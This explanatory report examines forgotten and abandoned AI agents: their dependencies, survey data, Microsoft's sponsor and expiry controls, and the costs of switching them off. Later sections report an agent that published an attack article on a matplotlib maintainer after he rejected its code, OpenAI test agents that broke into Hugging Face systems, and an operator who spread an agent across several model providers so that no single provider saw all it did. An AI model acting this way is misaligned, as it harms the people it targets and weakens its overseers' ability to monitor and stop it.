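### What keeps an agent running

The clerk's agent needs four things. A timer starts it each morning, though other agents start when an email or a message from another program arrives. A model service, usually run by another company, receives the agent's instructions and the new emails, and returns the price changes to make. Credentials, such as a password or an access key, let the agent enter those changes in the purchasing database. An account is charged for using the model.

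Nothing in this cycle depends on the clerk. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), "the agent stores the instruction, not the purpose." If the purchasing department moves to a new system, the agent will keep updating the old price list.

Removing any one of the four stops the agent from doing its job but leaves the others in place.

| What somebody removes | Who can usually do it | What remains |
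|---|---|---|
| The timer or other trigger | Whoever runs the automation software | Working credentials, and any other triggers |
| Access to the model | The model provider or its customer | Working credentials and the timer |
| The credentials | Administrators of the systems the agent uses | The timer and the bill for the model |
| The paying account | The finance department or the cardholder | Working credentials and the timer |

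An agent with no timer to start it looks shut down, but anyone who gets hold of its credentials can still use them. If somebody revokes only the credentials, the agent may keep calling the model every morning and running up charges for work it can't complete.

Running out of money is the only way an agent might stop without anyone switching it off. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each to pay for their own operation. None earned enough to continue before the money ran out, so the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. One agent later earned $5 by selling a book of essays to a stranger.

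The researchers in this experiment never abandoned the agents. According to their paper, they monitored the agents, repaired failures and could halt any of them. A more dramatic version has spread online, in which the researchers walked away, five agents shut down and the sixth supported itself as a freelancer. Enterprise DNA repeated that version from a thread on X, with a warning to treat the details carefully.

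A company's account with a model provider is much less likely to run out of money. The company may pay for hundreds of agents through one monthly invoice, which makes a forgotten agent hard to notice. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs on a blockchain (a shared record that no single company controls) and pays its own running costs. If its owner dies, nobody can switch it off. It stops only when its funds run out, and anyone who adds money can start it again. The paper is deliberately speculative and based on an invented technical standard dated 2035, so it is not evidence that such agents are common.

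### How many agents people have forgotten

A dormant agent is enabled but has not run for some time, perhaps because the emails that triggered it stopped arriving. It costs almost nothing because it doesn't call the model, but its credentials may still work. An active agent can spend money and make mistakes every day. People who find a dormant agent usually see only an entry in a list, while they can also come across an active agent's output.

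The largest count concerns dormant agents. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a 12-week scan in which the security vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents. Of the enabled agents, 76% had not run for 60 days and 44% for 180 days. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a message to a web address that didn't verify the sender. The agent would then run with whatever access it had kept.

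Pogorelec notes that some agents run only once a week, month or quarter. An agent that runs every 91 days would be in the 60-day figure about a third of the time but never in the 180-day figure. A yearly agent would be in the 180-day figure about half the time. Ordinary schedules therefore explain some of the 76% but probably little of the 44%, unless many of these agents do yearly jobs or wait for rare events.

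The 44% is well above the 25% of physical servers that Koomey and Taylor estimated to be comatose, based on a similar period of inactivity. The comparison is loose, because each figure comes from one vendor's customers. But a higher share for agents would not be surprising, since creating one can take minutes, and a dormant one takes up no rack space and costs almost nothing, so nobody has much reason to remove it. The scan does not show how many dormant agents had an owner who knew about them and wanted to keep them.

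The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 82% of them had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

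If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% of them had found an unknown agent and had no formal process for removing one, because 82% and 79% add up to 161%. This is probably the survey's most useful figure, since it covers both noticing an agent and lacking a set procedure for dealing with it. But an agent unknown to the security department may be in daily use elsewhere in the company, and a company without a formal process can still switch an agent off in an afternoon.

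Neither the scan nor the survey measures what happens after someone notices an abandoned agent. Arrakis counted agents that were still enabled, without establishing whether anyone had noticed them. Survey respondents answered questions about discovering agents, but the results don't show how many of those agents they stopped, kept on purpose or left alone. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that detecting and responding to agent incidents often took hours or days. People presumably respond more slowly to an agent that hasn't caused trouble.

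### Microsoft's sponsors

Microsoft has built several controls meant to ensure that someone is responsible for every agent. Its Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in a company's directory of accounts, so the company can see what the agent can access and disable it without affecting anything else.

Microsoft requires each of these identities to have at least one sponsor at creation. The sponsor is a person or group that understands the agent's business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, much as a server's owner does. Microsoft uses "owner" for a different, optional role: a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials.

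An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor generally becomes its sponsor by default. This is sensible at first, because nobody knows more about the agent. But the sponsorship record will become outdated when that employee leaves the job, just as ownership records for servers do.

Microsoft says administrators can add an automated task that passes an agent's sponsorship to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor moves or leaves. They can also add emails that tell the manager or any co-sponsors about the change. A third-party guide, *Control 2.26*, instead describes a built-in default for departing sponsors. The security vendor Semperis warns that an agent can still end up with no sponsor if a company deletes the sponsor's account, so companies would be wise to test this in their own systems.

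Even when the transfer works, the new sponsor gains authority over the agent but not the previous sponsor's knowledge of it. The purchasing manager is now listed as the price-list agent's sponsor and has the right to stop it, but may never have heard of it. If each of the manager's ten staff sponsors eight agents and a quarter of the staff leave or change jobs each year, the manager inherits about 20 agents a year. When the manager leaves, the agents pass to someone even less involved in the work.

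A written purpose would help. In the survey of 418 professionals, 59% said they clearly documented what their agents were for, so many inherited agents will come without an explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent's owner writes one line about its purpose and sets a date on which the agent stops unless somebody renews it. A good line for the clerk's agent would also name the event that makes the agent unnecessary, such as the move to a new purchasing system.

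Semperis points out that if a company disables a sponsor's account without deleting it, the agent still appears to have a sponsor, and Microsoft's overview page doesn't count it as unmanaged. Companies often disable a leaver's account first and delete it later, so until then the agent looks better supervised than it is. Semperis sells a product that finds such agents, but anyone can check the claim by looking up a sponsor's account.

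### Lists and expiry policies

Administrators can also find agents whose creators have left the organization, using a list that Microsoft announced in *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025). They can review each agent and then block or delete it, but only if it was built with one of two Microsoft tools. A later registry in Microsoft's Agent 365 also identifies unused and duplicate agents. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026), Microsoft's IT department still checks this inventory for accuracy and works with the product teams to resolve discrepancies.

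Lists of an organization's agents are likely to disagree because the agents are kept in different places. *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026), published by Orchestry, which sells such an inventory, describes four Microsoft administration pages that each cover a different set of agents and show different totals. One page has no report on agents that are files in document libraries, so an administrator has to search every site for them. None of these lists would include an agent that an employee runs on a private machine and pays for with a personal credit card.

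Other controls act on agents that nobody uses. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Microsoft still labels the policy a preview, and administrators have to enable it. In a March reply to a customer, Microsoft (2026) described similar rules that could disable or delete an unused agent if its owner ignored a warning. Once such rules are enabled, an unused agent is removed unless someone acts to keep it, as with a server that has an expiry date.

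An agent stays disabled for a full year before deletion, which is good because even a yearly job will come due while an administrator can still restore it. The 90-day limit suits quarterly jobs less well. An agent that runs every 91 days would lose its access the day before its next run, unless somebody acted on the warning a month earlier.

The policy's main weakness is that it covers only inactive agents. The clerk's agent runs every morning, so it will never go 60 days without activity and could keep running for years. Microsoft is also testing policies under which people must periodically confirm that they still need an agent. Those could catch active agents that nobody needs, but a manager with 20 inherited agents may confirm them all without checking.

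Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves and requires teams to attest that they still need theirs, according to its *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Deleting personal agents means that nobody inherits them, but it could disrupt colleagues who had come to rely on them. Microsoft limits this risk by restricting less technical staff to agents that only look things up.

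### What the finder would have to work out

Suppose an engineer at the invented company notices that the same account changes supplier prices at six every morning. To stop the agent safely, she has to take much the same steps as someone who finds a mysterious server.

The engineer first has to recognize that she is looking at an agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. At 43% of their organizations, agents used shared or generic service accounts, and at 31% some operated under a person's own identity. Most of the organizations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's, so the engineer might reasonably mistake the agent's activity for a colleague's.

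Someone who recognizes that it is an agent still needs to find a person who can explain it. The directory may list a purchasing manager who knows nothing about it. Asking IT who is responsible may not help much either. When an agent did something unintended, 28% of surveyed organizations held security or IT responsible, 25% held development or engineering responsible, and 18% held the business side responsible. Another 15% were unsure.

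It is harder to tell whether an AI agent is still being used than whether a server is. When staff check a server, they can discount activity such as backups and virus scans, but an abandoned agent keeps doing the same work that once made it useful. An agent that compiles prices, for example, still produces a list every morning, and an engineer can't tell from the list whether anyone reads it.

The agents in the *OpenLife* experiment show that activity is weak evidence that anyone is using an agent. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music that nobody had assigned. Early in the experiment, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. It would have looked busy to anyone counting its calls to the model. The agents also responded to each other's messages and sometimes got into loops, so two abandoned agents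 could each appear to have a regular user.

What people do with the output is better evidence. Somebody who relies on the price list will open it, ask about odd entries or complain when a price is wrong. If the engineer finds an uncorrected mistake from three months ago, probably nobody reads the list carefully. She could also check whether the accounts that open it belong to people or to other programs.

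Finally, she needs to know what depends on the agent. Another agent may rely on the clerk's, since Pogorelec reports that some of the agents Arrakis examined could pass tasks to others running under their own credentials. If the agent uses a shared account, revoking that account's password would also stop every other program that uses the account. Even in Microsoft's system, an administrator can disable too much. Companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and disabling a blueprint everywhere, instead of a single agent's identity, can break related agents in other organizations.

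### Applying the switch-off rule to an agent

Under the switch-off rule, an organization weighs the risk of switching something off by mistake against the cost and harm of leaving it on. The rule also applies to agents, though the risk, cost and harm look rather different for them.

Suppose the invented agent costs $15 a day, the allowance in the *OpenLife* experiment, or $5,475 a year. Suppose its credentials also carry a 1% chance each year of a break-in that does $500,000 of damage, which adds an expected $5,000 a year. If somebody still needs the agent, deleting it would cost the company $50,000, because nobody remembers how the clerk set it up. Disabling it and restoring it after a complaint would cost $1,000. If the company has to restore the agent, the table includes the lost saving in the cost of the mistake, as with a server's scream test.

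| Invented agent | Cost and expected harm of keeping it for a year | Break-even chance that somebody needs it, if deleted | Break-even chance, if disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | $5,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Still acting | $10,475 | 21% | 91% |

Given these figures, the company should disable either version of the agent even if somebody probably needs it, as long as that person would notice and complain. Deleting it requires much better evidence that nobody needs it. The table also leaves out the cost of the agent's own mistakes. If the agent got a price wrong and the company overpaid a supplier for months, the loss could easily exceed the cost of running the model.

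Those mistakes affect whether the engineer should pause the agent before looking for its owner. A server is usually better left on while she looks, because Uptime estimates that it costs only about $7 a day, which is little even over a month. Suppose that the agent's mistakes cost an average of $20 a day on top of its $15 daily bill, and that its work is worth $100 a day if somebody needs it. Pausing it saves $35 a day, so a pause is worthwhile on average if the chance that somebody needs the agent is below 35%. She should therefore pause an agent like this one before she looks for its owner.

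Pausing an agent is technically easy if it has its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can do it by selecting the agent in a list and clicking "Disable". Resuming the agent later doesn't depend on hardware surviving a restart. Organizations can also revoke access very quickly once somebody with authority has a list of accounts, as the IRS did after its auditors warned it about former employees.

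Stopping an agent abruptly carries some risks. It may be halfway through a task, with some prices updated and others not, or it may have promised a supplier a reply. If it resumes a month later, it may act on a backlog of old emails. An engineer who has the choice should pause it between runs and read its instructions before anyone turns it back on.

### Why the finder might still do nothing

The rule describes the company's interest, but the engineer has the same personal reasons to do nothing as an administrator who finds an unused server. If she says nothing and the agent later makes an expensive mistake, few people will know she had noticed the agent.

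Permission rules can make someone who notices an abandoned agent more hesitant to switch it off. Under the arrangement described in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the person listed as an agent's manager can't disable or delete it. A sponsor can disable it, but has to ask an administrator, or the agent's technical owner if it has one, to turn it back on. A person who has inherited the role of sponsor and isn't sure about the agent may therefore be reluctant to disable it.

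A dormant agent gives the finder even less reason to act. It has no noticeable bill and produces no bad output, and although its credentials could be misused, nobody has misused them yet. It is the closest equivalent of an unused server, and judging by what happens with servers, many people who found one would probably leave it enabled. An automatic inactivity policy suits this problem because no individual has to take the blame for disabling the agent.

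An abandoned agent that does obvious damage is probably more likely to be stopped than an unused server, which rarely does anything that people notice. Once a supplier complains about wrong orders, someone at the company has to respond, and others can see if nobody does. A sudden bill has a similar effect, especially if it comes out of the budget of someone who can cancel the payment.

The clerk's agent falls between the two. It acts every day, so an inactivity policy won't catch it, and it costs too little to attract attention. Its work looks useful, so the engineer can easily persuade herself that somebody must want the list. Of the agents that people notice, this kind seems the most likely to be left running for a bad reason.

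### Half-finished removals

An organization that tries to switch off an agent can still leave part of it enabled. The software vendor Rencore describes a "half-decommissioned" agent, in which somebody has disabled the user account that gave the agent a mailbox and a presence in the company's chat system but has left the agent's underlying identity enabled. The agent appears to colleagues to be gone, but it can still obtain access to other systems and act in them.

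*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. Revoking access ends the agent's current session, but its registration may remain and other systems may still trust it. Full removal means deleting the agent from every permission list and handing over or shutting down anything it owns. A server that staff have only switched off leaves similar remnants.

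Disabling an agent before deleting it is still the right approach, as it is with servers, but nobody may come back to delete it. A disabled agent draws even less attention than a dormant one, and unless a policy deletes it on a set date, someone may eventually re-enable it without knowing why a colleague turned it off.

### The nearest documented case

No published account appears to describe someone recognizing that an agent was abandoned and then leaving it running. Vendors tell similar stories, such as a hypothetical one from 1Kosmos, introduced with "Imagine this", in which an agent orders 500 laptops three months after its creator has left.

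The closest real case involves an agent called MJ Rathbun. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the account of a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular programming library. After he rejected code that the agent had submitted, it published a long article attacking him. The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had set it up to find and fix errors in scientific software, and left it running for six days after the article appeared.

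This agent was not abandoned, but its operator supervised it only lightly. The operator read its blog and sent it short messages, usually of five to ten words, and after the attack told it to "act more professional". The agent managed its own reminders and schedule, and the operator usually told it to answer comments without asking. The operator also claims not to have read the article before the agent published it.

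The case shows that an operator can leave an agent on despite having full authority over it, knowing its purpose and having seen the harm. None of the usual obstacles to switching off servers applied. The operator did not explain the delay. The maintainer guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it, a motive with no obvious counterpart for servers.

The evidence is limited because the operator is anonymous and nobody has published full records of what the agent did. The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the operator did order the attack, the six days are not evidence of neglect.

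### Finders outside the organization

The maintainer was in a much weaker position than the engineer at the invented company. He could reject the agent's code and write about what had happened, but he had no access to the machine it ran on and at first did not know who operated it. After the operator came forward, the maintainer asked them to shut the agent down. The agent's account on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code, then became inactive.

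A stranger harmed by an AI agent can easily see the harm but usually can't tell whether the agent is abandoned, carelessly supervised or doing exactly what its operator wants. The stranger also doesn't know who, if anyone, benefits from the agent, and so can't judge what would be lost by stopping it. Someone who finds a server that seems unused can at least unplug a cable, but the stranger may have no similar way to stop the agent.

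Someone who notices an abandoned agent often cannot find out whom to ask about it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports on volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a few posts, and much of the work has not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell who was running the agents.

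Agents that visit websites for legitimate reasons are nearly as anonymous. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from the security company Arkose Labs, which classified 77% of the agent sessions it saw as legitimate. Of those, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. By these figures, a website that blocked all agents would mostly turn away legitimate visitors. Arkose sells protection against unwanted automated traffic and used its own methods to classify the sessions.

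Large organizations can have the same difficulty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the attack and that OpenAI took longer to realize the agents were its own. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorized activity in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Nobody had abandoned these agents, but the delay shows that people can notice an agent's activity long before they understand it.

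Unlike a stranger, a hosting provider, which rents out the computer an agent runs on, can stop the machine within minutes and has the customer's billing details. But it normally doesn't know what its customers' programs are for, and an abandoned agent whose bills are paid looks like any other customer's program. If the provider stops a machine by mistake, it may lose the customer or break its contract, so it has good reason to act only after a complaint or a failed payment.

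The company that supplies an agent's model can also cut the agent off, but may see only part of what it does. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent did. If one provider had closed the operator's account, the agent could presumably have continued with another.

Platforms where an agent posts or trades can close its account, which protects their own users but does not stop the agent elsewhere. When websites blocked some of the *OpenLife* agents' attempts to earn money, the agents tried other approaches. Closing an account can also destroy evidence. The matplotlib maintainer asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account so that the public record would survive.

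Requiring agents to carry a contact address would help. The maintainer could then have written to the operator on the first day, and a website owner could ask about an unfamiliar agent before blocking it. But an abandoned agent's address may belong to someone who left years ago. In that case, an outsider's best chance of getting the agent stopped is a hosting provider or platform that will pause it when its operator doesn't reply.
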